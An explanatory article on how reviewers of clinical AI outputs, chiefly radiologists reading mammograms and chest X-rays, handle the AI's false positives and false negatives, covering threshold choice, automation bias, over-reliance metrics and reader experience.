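# Explaining False Positives and False Negatives to People Who Review Clinical AI Outputs

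## Error types, human review and automation bias

Clinical AI systems read scans, summarise patient records and recommend whether an insurer should pay for a treatment. Hospitals and insurers often require a reviewer, who may be a radiologist, a ward doctor or an insurer's medical director, to accept, change or reject the output before it affects a patient or a claim. The system can report a disease or other finding that is absent (a false positive, or false alarm) or fail to report one that is present (a false negative, or miss). The reviewer's job is to catch both kinds of error, but experiments going back to the 1990s show that people who work with an automated aid often repeat its errors, including ones they would not have made alone.

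An AI tool and a radiologist can both miss the same breast cancer. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24,427 patients screened at Johns Hopkins between August 2024 and February 2025. One radiologist read each mammogram with the output of a commercial tool, Transpara, on view. Within a year of a screen that the radiologist had passed as normal, 18 patients were diagnosed with cancer, and Transpara had given eight of them a low risk score. Of all 18 cancers, eight showed up as a lump, nine on an extra MRI scan for patients at high risk, and one by chance on a chest scan.

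### The four outcomes

Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 98. Its vendor classifies scores up to 42 as low, 43 to 74 as intermediate and 75 or more as elevated. Suppose a hospital treats scores of 43 or more as flagged outputs, meaning the AI reports what it is designed to detect, and lower scores as clean outputs. Each examination falls into one of four cells. The counts below cover the 19,287 Johns Hopkins patients who had no earlier breast surgery and no biopsy clip (a small marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a sample).

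| | Cancer present | No cancer within a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** (43 or more) | True positive: 151 | False positive (false alarm): 6,812 |
| **Clean** (42 or less) | False negative (miss): 13 | True negative: 12,311 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the AI flags (151 of 164, or 92.1%). Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it does not flag (12,311 of 19,123, or 64.4%). Both rates are calculated from patients whose true condition is already known. A reviewer has only the output, and needs to know the share of flagged cases that are wrong (the false discovery rate) or the share of unflagged cases that are wrong (the false omission rate). These depend on how common the condition is as well as on sensitivity and specificity. The same four outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives) apply to an insurance claim, though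 there "positive" may mean a reason to pay or a reason to refuse.

A cancer that appears after a negative AI output is counted as a false negative, but in many cases there was probably nothing visible on the image. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 cancers found between screening rounds. An AI model had given 19 of them a low score. For 12 of those 19, the radiologists judged the earlier mammogram a true negative, even though they now knew about the cancer.

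Transpara marks suspicious areas, and an examination can count as a "true positive" even when its high score came from the wrong area. Across all the patients at Johns Hopkins, 188 of 205 cancers were in examinations that scored 43 or more, but the tool marked the cancer itself in only 175. Of the 18 cancers that the radiologists missed, ten had scores of 43 or more, and in seven of those ten the mark was somewhere else in the breast. A radiologist could correctly dismiss such a mark and still miss the cancer.

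### Moving the threshold

Someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which the output changes from clean to flagged. Ten invented mammograms can illustrate the effect of that choice. The three patients with cancer have scores of 35, 62 and 88. The seven patients without cancer have scores of 8, 14, 21, 40, 47, 55 and 71.

| Threshold | Cancers flagged | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
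|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 100% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 86% |
| 30 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 100% | 43% |

No threshold classifies all ten patients correctly, because one healthy patient scored 71, higher than two of the patients with cancer. With a lower threshold, the tool would miss fewer cancers but flag more healthy patients. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the hospital would need a tool that separates the two groups better.

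The real tradeoff is much steeper because healthy patients vastly outnumber those with cancer. In Ambinder and colleagues' figures, a threshold of 75 flags 81 of 164 cancers and produces 514 false alarms. Lowering it to 43 flags 151 cancers but produces 6,812 false alarms, or about 90 more for each additional cancer flagged. So a reviewer who hears that a tool has "92% sensitivity" needs to know the threshold used. Nine of the 18 cancers that the Johns Hopkins radiologists cleared had intermediate scores, so the tool would flag them at 43 but not at 75.

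### Where the reviewer comes in

The threshold settles which errors the AI makes. The workflow settles which of them a person has a chance to catch.

In one arrangement, the reviewer reads the case and commits to a view before seeing the AI output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the ideal version, in which the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the output as one more item of evidence and looks into any disagreement. Sánchez offers this as a way of thinking about reliance and does not claim to have observed clinicians who work like this. Under this arrangement, the reviewer already has an opinion when a false positive appears. If the reviewer and the AI both miss a finding, however, the error gets through because no disagreement prompts a second look.

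The Johns Hopkins radiologists, by contrast, saw the AI output from the start. A flag draws the reader's attention to a specific spot, so false positives get some scrutiny. When the tool flags nothing, the only protection against a missed cancer is for the reader to search as carefully as they would without the tool. The same is true when a cancer lies outside the marked area.

Some proposals go further and have people check only the flagged cases, so nobody checks the cases the AI misses. The number of misses depends on the threshold, and *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* estimates it using past scans from Norway's national programme. If the programme had left the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations unread, 1.8% of the cancers its radiologists found at screening would have been in those examinations. If it had flagged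 only the top 3%, 18.5% of those cancers would have been in the unread examinations. These estimates make the arrangement look better than it is because they count only cancers that human readers found. The highest-scoring 10% of examinations included 93% of the cancers found at screening but only 38% of those that surfaced between screens.

In a milder version, a person reviews every case, but some cases get more review than others. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas highlighted, according to Medindia's *AI Mammography Detects Early Aggressive Breast Cancers*. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for two radiologists without AI, and Sánchez reports that reading workload fell by 44%. A programme can therefore find more cancer overall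 even if its reviewers make the kinds of errors described here.

Finally, a reviewer may receive a recommended decision (treat, discharge, refuse the claim) and sign it off. Either kind of error can go unnoticed, because the evidence against the recommendation is usually in the record and the reviewer may read only the recommendation. No one checks cases that the system settles without a signature. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) cites European data-protection guidance that, for human involvement to be meaningful, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

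Holm and colleagues also show how a conscientious person can fail at this. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department examines a patient with chest pain and consults an AI system, following the department's guideline. She believes that the system diagnoses better than the average cardiologist. It gives a probability of 76% for condition A, 13% for condition B and 11% for a group of rarer conditions combined. The symptoms fit A, so she treats for A. But the patient has one of the rarer conditions, for which that treatment is dangerous. Holm and colleagues suggest that overruling the system might have felt to her like overruling a senior colleague on the phone.

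### Automation bias

Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to a commission error, in which the person acts on a wrong suggestion, as the junior doctor did, or an omission error, in which the person fails to act because nothing prompted them to.

With a simple detector, false alarms can lead to commission errors and misses can lead to omission errors. This correspondence is weaker when the system recommends decisions. A doctor who follows wrong advice to send a patient home makes a commission error, because the doctor acted on a suggestion, even though the underlying fault is a missed disease. A "low risk" label on a mammogram is harder to classify, since one reader may treat it as advice and another as the absence of an alert.

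The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. In the 1990s, as flight computers were taking over navigation and fault detection, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which the automation could lead them to make either kind of error. They described automation bias as "recently documented" and attributed it to the use of automated cues as a mental shortcut, or "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

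In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether inattention alone could explain why pilots miss things when they use a computer. Eighty students did a simulated flight task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six occasions. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The wrong instructions caused even more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, even though accurate gauges on the same screen showed that the instructions were wrong.

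Still, the aid prevented more errors than it caused. Over the whole session, students with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Skitka then compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs and found that a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

Automation bias does not seem confined to beginners, such as students doing joystick tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to then, found it in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) systematically reviewed the effect in medicine, concentrating on clinical decision support, the software that gives clinicians alerts and advice. They noted that most studies found better overall performance with such software, but that researchers often failed to recognise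 the new errors it introduced.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without the software, and most of the errors they missed could have done serious harm. By 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration was citing automation bias as one reason it wants clinicians to review software recommendations independently, according to *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a summary of new FDA guidance by the law firm AGG.

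A related concept, automation complacency, is the failure to notice errors in a system that has usually been reliable. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, it is worst when people are doing several tasks at once and are near the end of a shift. It overlaps with automation bias, and in a clinic it would be hard to say which of the two led a reviewer to miss a particular error.

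For current diagnostic AI, the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of benefit. Sánchez found that randomised trials support the gains in detection, but that mostly single or weakly designed studies support the claim that reliance on AI impairs clinicians. Such studies can show that the effect occurs, but they don't establish how large it is in practice.

### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. To measure it, an experimenter needs to know what the reviewer would have decided without the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a method proposed by Schemmer and colleagues: the participant records an answer, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. Only cases where exactly one of the first two answers is right are informative.

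| Reviewer's own answer | AI's answer | Reviewer then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Incorrect self-reliance |

In an invented example, a reviewer reads 200 scans and answers "cancer" or "no cancer" for each. The reviewer and the AI are both right on 150 scans and both wrong on 10. Only the reviewer is right on another 20, and only the AI is right on the remaining 20. After seeing the AI's answers, the reviewer abandons the right answer on 8 of the 20 scans that only the reviewer had right, and corrects 15 of the 20 that only the AI had right. The number of correct answers rises from 170 to 177. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would see this gain but miss the over-reliance rate of 40%,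 which comes from the 8 in 20 scans where the reviewer was the only safeguard against the AI's error and accepted it.

Tracking agreement would not reveal the over-reliance either. This reviewer's final answers agree with the AI's on 183 of the 200 scans. A colleague whose unaided answers matched the AI's on 183 scans, and who never changed one, would show the same agreement with no over-reliance. Von Felten and colleagues point out that when a person and an AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply reached the same view. That applies to the eight Johns Hopkins patients with low scores. The radiologists saw the AI's output from the beginning and recorded no answer beforehand, so they may have missed the eight cancers because of automation bias, or because they would have seen nothing on those images anyway.

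Recording an answer first does not give a perfectly clean baseline either. In von Felten and colleagues' experiment, 46 people sorted fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue fever, and the researchers noticed that repeated contact with the AI could shift even the answers participants gave before seeing its advice. After many cases, the "unaided" answer partly reflects what the reviewer has picked up from the AI. Using a separate group that works without the aid, as in Skitka's experiment, avoids this problem, but it yields only an average difference between groups and cannot show which reviewer the aid misled on which case.

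## How missed findings and false alarms change a reviewer's decision

The Johns Hopkins radiologists left no record of what they would have decided without AI, but two experiments allow that comparison. In each, radiologists read a set of images unaided and later reread them with AI outputs, some of which were wrong. In both, radiologists missed many more cancers when the AI wrongly marked images as clean. Wrong flags led radiologists to raise more false alarms in one experiment, but radiologists in the other raised fewer.

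### Wrong outputs on mammograms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader judged 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial tool from Lunit, which scores suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked every region that scored 10 or more. The researchers picked the cases so that the tool would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked harmless tissue in 14 normal mammograms. It correctly marked the cancer in another 26 cases and left the remaining six, which were normal, unmarked.

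The AI missed cancers in 14 women. Without the AI, a typical reader recalled ten of them for further tests (median sensitivity 71%). With the AI on screen, a typical reader recalled only five or six (39%).

By contrast, readers did better with AI on the 14 normal mammograms that it had falsely marked. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so a typical reader correctly cleared three of these women without AI and five or six with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of the 14 mammograms, on which the AI had placed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this healthy woman when they read without AI, but only two did after seeing the marks.

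Even with AI, the median reader would have recalled more than half of the healthy women in the study, so Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, is too generous in crediting the readers with "good specificity". Hall also concludes that false marks pose a comparatively low risk to a radiologist's judgement, but the result shows only that they did not make a poor performance worse.

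The eye tracker recorded fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without. Fixations also became slightly shorter, falling from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib and colleagues report this for the normal cases with false marks, whereas AuntMinnie reports it for the missed cancers. When the AI was right, the readers' fixations did not change. Median reading time rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds with none to 34 seconds with four or more.

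This was a pilot study with ten readers, one vendor's software and only six normal cases that the tool did not flag. The readers knew mammography well but had little practice with AI. They always did the AI round second, so their behaviour could have changed for reasons unrelated to the tool. But a second viewing does not easily explain the fall from ten cancers to five or six, because it should, if anything, have made the cancers easier to spot.

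### Sham results on chest X-rays

In an earlier experiment, from 2023, six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, each time saying whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI results. In the other three, a simulated AI result, "Normal" or "Abnormal", appeared in the corner of each image, and an experimenter read it aloud over a video call.

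The researchers wrote all the results themselves and used the same ones in every session, but told the radiologists that they were testing a different AI program each time. They made 12 deliberate errors, labelling four X-rays with cancer "Normal" and eight without cancer "Abnormal". One radiologist did not fully believe the cover story, so the analysis covers the other five.

Depending on the session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI result would either stay in the patient's file or be deleted. In the final session, a box also outlined the suspicious region on every image labelled "Abnormal".

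| Session | Misses on the four X-rays wrongly labelled "Normal" | False alarms on the eight X-rays wrongly labelled "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, box shown | 20.7% | 80.5% |

All the increases over the session without AI were statistically significant except the rise in false alarms in the box session, which fell just short (p = 0.052). The radiologists almost never missed the four easy cancers on their own, but missed them about a third of the time when the wrong label appeared in the corner and the result was kept on file. Correct labels improved the radiologists' accuracy in all three AI sessions.

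Deleting the result lowered false alarms from 86.0% to 80.5%. It also seemed to lower misses, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that radiologists are reluctant to contradict an AI when the disagreement will be on record, perhaps because of the legal risk. None of the participants faced that risk, so the experiment provides little evidence of how strong this effect would be in a hospital.

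With the box, misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7%, even though these misses were on images without boxes, since only "Abnormal" images had them. The researchers attribute the drop to the boxes saving effort on flagged images, which left the radiologists more attention for the others. But the box session always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time, so familiarity could have produced some or all of the improvement.

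Each miss rate is based on only 20 readings (five radiologists each reading four X-rays). The 95% confidence interval is 21.5% to 46.9% for the 33.0% figure and 19.4% to 82.3% for the false-alarm rate without AI. The experiment is good evidence that wrong labels lead radiologists both to miss findings and to raise false alarms, but it is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

### Why the two experiments disagree on false alarms

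Wrong flags raised the false alarm rate on chest X-rays from 51.4% to as much as 86.0%, but on mammograms the rate fell from 79% to 61%. Neither team set out to explain this difference, so the explanations below are inferences.

One possible explanation is that the readers saw low scores. A radiologist who sees the word "Abnormal" learns that the AI has detected something, but not how strong the evidence is. A score of 10 or 35 out of 100 indicates that the evidence is weak. Taib and colleagues counted a normal mammogram as a false positive if any region scored 10 or more, which is a very low threshold. Swedish researchers who tested a Lunit tool used a threshold of 40, chosen in an earlier study to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist. At that threshold, the mammogram with marks of 35, 35 and 10 would have had a clean output. If many of the 14 cases were like it, the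 readers were right to relax, because the AI's output was close to an all-clear.

Another possible explanation is that the region is visible. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and recognise a harmless calcium deposit, but a word in the corner gives them nothing to inspect. This probably matters, but the chest X-ray experiment suggests that it isn't enough, because false alarms were still at 80.5% with a box around the region.

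*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), a small study, offers similar evidence. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with simulated AI boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them. On 12 of the normal X-rays, the researchers had drawn a box around something often mistaken for a tumour, such as overlapping ribs or a nipple shadow. The three radiologists judged 12, 7 and 12 of these X-rays correctly without boxes, and 11, 2 and 10 with them. All three did worse with the boxes, although one accounted for most of the change.

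Whether a reviewer rejects a false alarm also depends on what is inside the marked region. Showing reviewers where to look is of limited use if what they find there looks like cancer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists in Strasbourg acted as second readers, checking marks made by either an AI or another radiologist. They rejected 29 of the AI's 46 false marks on coarse, benign calcium deposits (63%), 81 of 177 on fine calcium deposits (46%), and 9 of 42 on benign lumps (21%).

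The difficulty of the cases could also have contributed. The mammogram readers were wrong about 79% of the normal cases before they saw any AI output, so they had little room to get worse. The chest radiologists were wrong about 51.4%, so their error rate could have moved a long way in either direction. This would explain why false alarms on mammograms did not rise much, but not why they fell.

The scores seem to be the best of these explanations, since low scores would give readers a reason to recall fewer women. They would also explain the missed cancers, because a reader who trusts low scores will worry less about a cancer that scores low. A direct test would show the same false marks to the same readers with and without scores.

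### Earlier experiments in breast screening

In an earlier study by the Swedish researchers, radiologists missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms when they used AI. Three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two radiologists assessed each case separately and discussed it if either found it suspicious, as they would in ordinary screening. They read the cases first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with the Lunit tool. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed before but missed 39 they had found. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

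Nearly all the changes went from suspicious to clear. The first reader on each case made that change 66 times and the second reader 102 times, while the two together made the opposite change only six times. They had rated most of the cleared cases in the middle of a five-point scale of suspicion. The first reader was right to clear these mid-scale cases 61% of the time, and the second reader 70%. Readers rarely gave up a strong suspicion, and they were more likely to wrongly dismiss a subtle sign, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, than an obvious one.

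The Swedish researchers describe two kinds of automation bias. In the first, the reader shifts towards the AI's own balance of misses and false alarms, so one rises as the other falls. In the second, the reader follows the AI's wrong suggestions of both kinds, so both rise. Taib and colleagues' mammogram results resemble the first pattern and the chest X-ray results resemble the second. Calling both "automation bias" hides the fact that, in the first pattern, additional misses come with fewer false alarms.

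It is unclear how much a screening programme would reduce false alarms by using the AI, because the tests contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does. When radiologists originally screened these Swedish women, specificity was 98%. In the experiment it was 67% without AI, probably because the readers sensed that cancer was common and became quicker to suspect it. The AI was set up for ordinary screening, and using it brought specificity part of the way back up. Radiologists in a real screening programme are already cautious about recalling women, so the AI would have fewer false alarms to prevent. The same reasoning may apply to the rise in specificity that Taib and colleagues found.

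False negatives from computer aids were causing harm before modern AI. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of R2 ImageChecker, a program that marked areas of a mammogram that deserved a look. Twenty British readers judged 60 cases with its prompts, and 19 others judged the same cases without them. Thirty of the cases were cancers, which the researchers had chosen so that the program missed 20 of them.

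| Prompts on the cancer case | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| On the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| None | 21% | 46% |

The largest gap was on cancers with no prompts. Prompts in the wrong place did less harm, perhaps because they kept the reader looking at the image. The difference for correctly prompted cancers could be due to chance. The researchers ran the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results, so they could not assign readers to groups at random. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. After the researchers reclassified those six as normal, the gap on unprompted cancers remained, at 33% against 54%.

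Many readers did not notice how badly the program was performing. It had missed about a third of the cancers in the sets they had read before, and it missed two-thirds in this one. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the proportion of cancers missed was unchanged. Five found the prompts more useful than before, because fewer were distracting.

### How a flag and a clean output direct the search

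To check a flag, the radiologist looks at the marked spot, compares it with the other view and the other breast, and decides whether it is suspicious. The check takes a few seconds and ends with that decision. If the AI has missed something, the radiologist has to find it on an image where nothing is marked, with no obvious point at which to stop looking.

Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, classify misses of cancers visible on an image by whether the radiologist looked at the cancer and for how long. In a search error, the radiologist never looks directly at the cancer. In a recognition error, the radiologist looks at it for less than half a second. In a decision error, the radiologist looks for longer but still dismisses it.

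A clean output could contribute to any of these. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that the reader may stop searching too soon, or may see an ambiguous sign and dismiss it because there was no prompt. In the second case, the reader is using the software for a job its makers did not intend, since R2 ImageChecker was supposed to help readers find things, not judge what they had found.

Taib and colleagues' eye tracking supports the first route, but that route probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Readers made about 6% fewer fixations per second on the cancers that the AI missed, but their sensitivity on those cancers fell by almost half. In some cases they probably saw the cancer and dismissed it. The Swedish results fit this, since readers there mostly gave up suspicions that were weak to begin with.

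*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) reanalyses data on individual spots from a trial in which 50 readers judged the same cases with and without the program R2 ImageChecker. The original analysis had found no overall effect on accuracy, but the new one, covering 59 cancer cases, found opposing effects that had cancelled out. Among the less obvious cancers, readers marked signs of cancer 4.7 percentage points less often when the program had failed to prompt them correctly, and 1.6 points more often when it had prompted them correctly.

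False prompts made readers 12.3 points more likely to mark a harmless spot, but only 4.9 points more likely to rate it as suspicious, so readers looked at many of the falsely prompted spots and then dismissed them. When a reader never notices an unprompted cancer, they have no similar chance to correct the error.

Relying on a clean output, one with no prompts, can be reasonable. R2 ImageChecker placed about two prompts on the average case and left few normal cases unmarked, so a case with no prompts was more likely to be normal. Alberdi and colleagues object to the word "complacency" for this reason. They suspect that some dependence on the prompts is unavoidable and that only changing the software's design can control it.

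Looking at less of the image can also be an advantage. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With the Transpara tool, the radiologists' reading time hardly changed, but they looked directly at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1% and spent 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4 on the area containing the cancer.

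In the study, accuracy as measured by the AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer case a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen normal one. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

How the tool displayed its results may have helped. Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025) reports that the radiologists saw an overall risk category first and had to click a button to see the marks. The researchers think that the radiologists began with their usual search and turned to the marked areas only after clicking. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions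 more than entire breast on mammo* describes a 72-year-old woman whom the AI rated low risk. One radiologist's gaze covered 12.3% of the breast without AI and 9.2% with it, which did no harm because she had no cancer.

The results of Gommers and colleagues are compatible with those of Taib and colleagues. Gommers and colleagues averaged over all cases, and their AI was usually right, whereas Taib and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the AI was wrong, in a set chosen to include many of them. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, contrasts Taib and colleagues' study with one published a week later, in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. Pesapane argues that the human reader explains the difference, but the number of AI errors in the test set could also explain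 much of it.

Suppose a tool flags 92 of every 100 cancers, roughly as Transpara did at Johns Hopkins with a threshold of 43. Suppose radiologists catch 71% of the other eight without AI and 39% with it, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. They would then miss two or three more of every 100 cancers because the AI failed to flag them. The tool would make up for this if it helped them catch three more of the 92 it flags. A programme could easily find more cancers overall with the tool, but the patients it helped would be different from those whose cancers were missed because of it.

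The narrower search may not carry over to other kinds of image. In the study by Matsumoto and colleagues, correctly placed boxes on chest X-rays led radiologists to look at more of the lungs and take about five seconds longer. The eye-tracking analysis covered only those correct boxes, so it can't show how outputs with no boxes affected the search. A hint comes from the radiologists' decisions on 12 X-rays that had a tumour but no boxes. One radiologist went from eight correct answers without AI to two with it. The other two improved slightly, from seven to eight and from five to seven.

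If clean outputs cause misses by cutting the search short, making people search first should reduce those misses. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory test of this idea. Participants who had to search a mammogram and give an answer before seeing the software's cues missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the cues from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. When the cues were correct, however, they missed 11% of cancers instead of 6%. The British readers in the 2004 experiment were also told to examine the films before looking at the prompts, but they didn't have to commit to an answer first.

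### Why misses are harder to catch

In the Strasbourg study, second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and 20 of 52 misses (38%), counting first readings by both the AI and radiologists. With so few misses, the difference could be due to chance. Sossavi and colleagues also found that second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. The second readers applied this extra scrutiny mainly to the AI's false alarms.

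Reviewers also learn about the two kinds of error at different speeds. When a woman is recalled because of a false alarm, further tests usually show that she doesn't have cancer. A missed cancer is discovered only if it appears later, at the next screening round or in between. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) gives figures for the Dutch programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram. In 2024 the programme recalled 20,002 women, of whom 6,303 had cancer, so about 13,700 recalls were false alarms. Around 2,200 women a year are diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of a negative screen.

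The errors reviewers see most often probably shape their opinion of a tool. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used AI to look for bleeding inside the skull. Only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, while 43.1% agreed that the tool rarely missed an important bleed. A third thought the time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits. Two of the 65 said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. Radiologists in the experiments changed their decisions far more readily than these answers would imply, which suggests that people may not notice their own reliance on AI. In a study from Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases.

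Even researchers can overlook findings that both radiologists and AI tools miss. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency head scans, each read by two radiologists and three AI tools. Its caption to a set of AI false alarms describes them as "often easily dismissible by human readers". Experts reviewed a scan again if any radiologist or tool reported a bleed. They did not review the other 3,517 scans, which all five had called negative, so the study would have counted a patient as healthy if all five had missed the same bleed.

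A tool can also start to miss more findings without anyone noticing. Hall quotes an editorial on Taib and colleagues' study in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a reliable AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases resembling its own patients. Relying on users to report a problem would be risky, since the readers in the 2004 experiment failed to notice that their software was missing twice its usual share of cancers.

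The claim that misses are harder to catch than false alarms has limits. On chest X-rays, wrong "Abnormal" labels raised false alarms by up to 35 percentage points and wrong "Normal" labels raised misses by up to 30, so reviewers were about as easy to mislead in either direction. The claim is strongest when a flag points to a specific place, indicates how strong the evidence is, and marks something a trained reviewer can recognise as harmless.

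How reviewers respond to false alarms affects where a hospital should set its threshold. Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors choose thresholds that minimise misses, because readers may dismiss false marks, but without increasing the number of marks, because more marks meant longer reading times. For any given tool, these aims conflict, since lowering the threshold to reduce misses also adds marks. At Johns Hopkins, the lower threshold would produce about 90 more false alarms for each additional cancer flagged. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the false alarms reviewers would dismiss, which has varied widely across experiments so far.

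## Which reviewers and working conditions raise the risk

Some of that variation comes from the reviewers. In most experiments, wrong AI outputs mislead less experienced readers more often, but they mislead experts too. Working conditions probably matter as well, although researchers have tested few of them with clinical AI.

### Experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category suggested by a sham AI system that the radiologists believed was real. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

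| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Inexperienced radiologists were the most influenced by suggested categories that were too high, which push a reader towards a false alarm. Their mean bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most experienced.

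Every reading came with an AI suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. If the 12 mammograms were unusually hard, the experienced radiologists might have done better on them than the others even without AI.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall that can burst) on 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI tool and once without it. On ten of the scans, the tool had marked something harmless, such as a looping blood vessel.

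Three trainees with a year or less of experience in brain imaging rated 19 of 30 falsely marked spots as certainly healthy without AI, but only seven with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI nine times without AI and 21 times with it. Three board-certified radiologists rated 18 spots as certainly healthy without AI and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Three specialist neuroradiologists gave 19 spots that rating both with and without AI.

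The trainees also gained the most from the tool. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while the other two groups already found nearly all the aneurysms without it. The trainees' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but with so few readings the drop was not statistically significant. A hospital that withheld the tool from trainees would avoid some false alarms, but the trainees would miss aneurysms they could have found with it.

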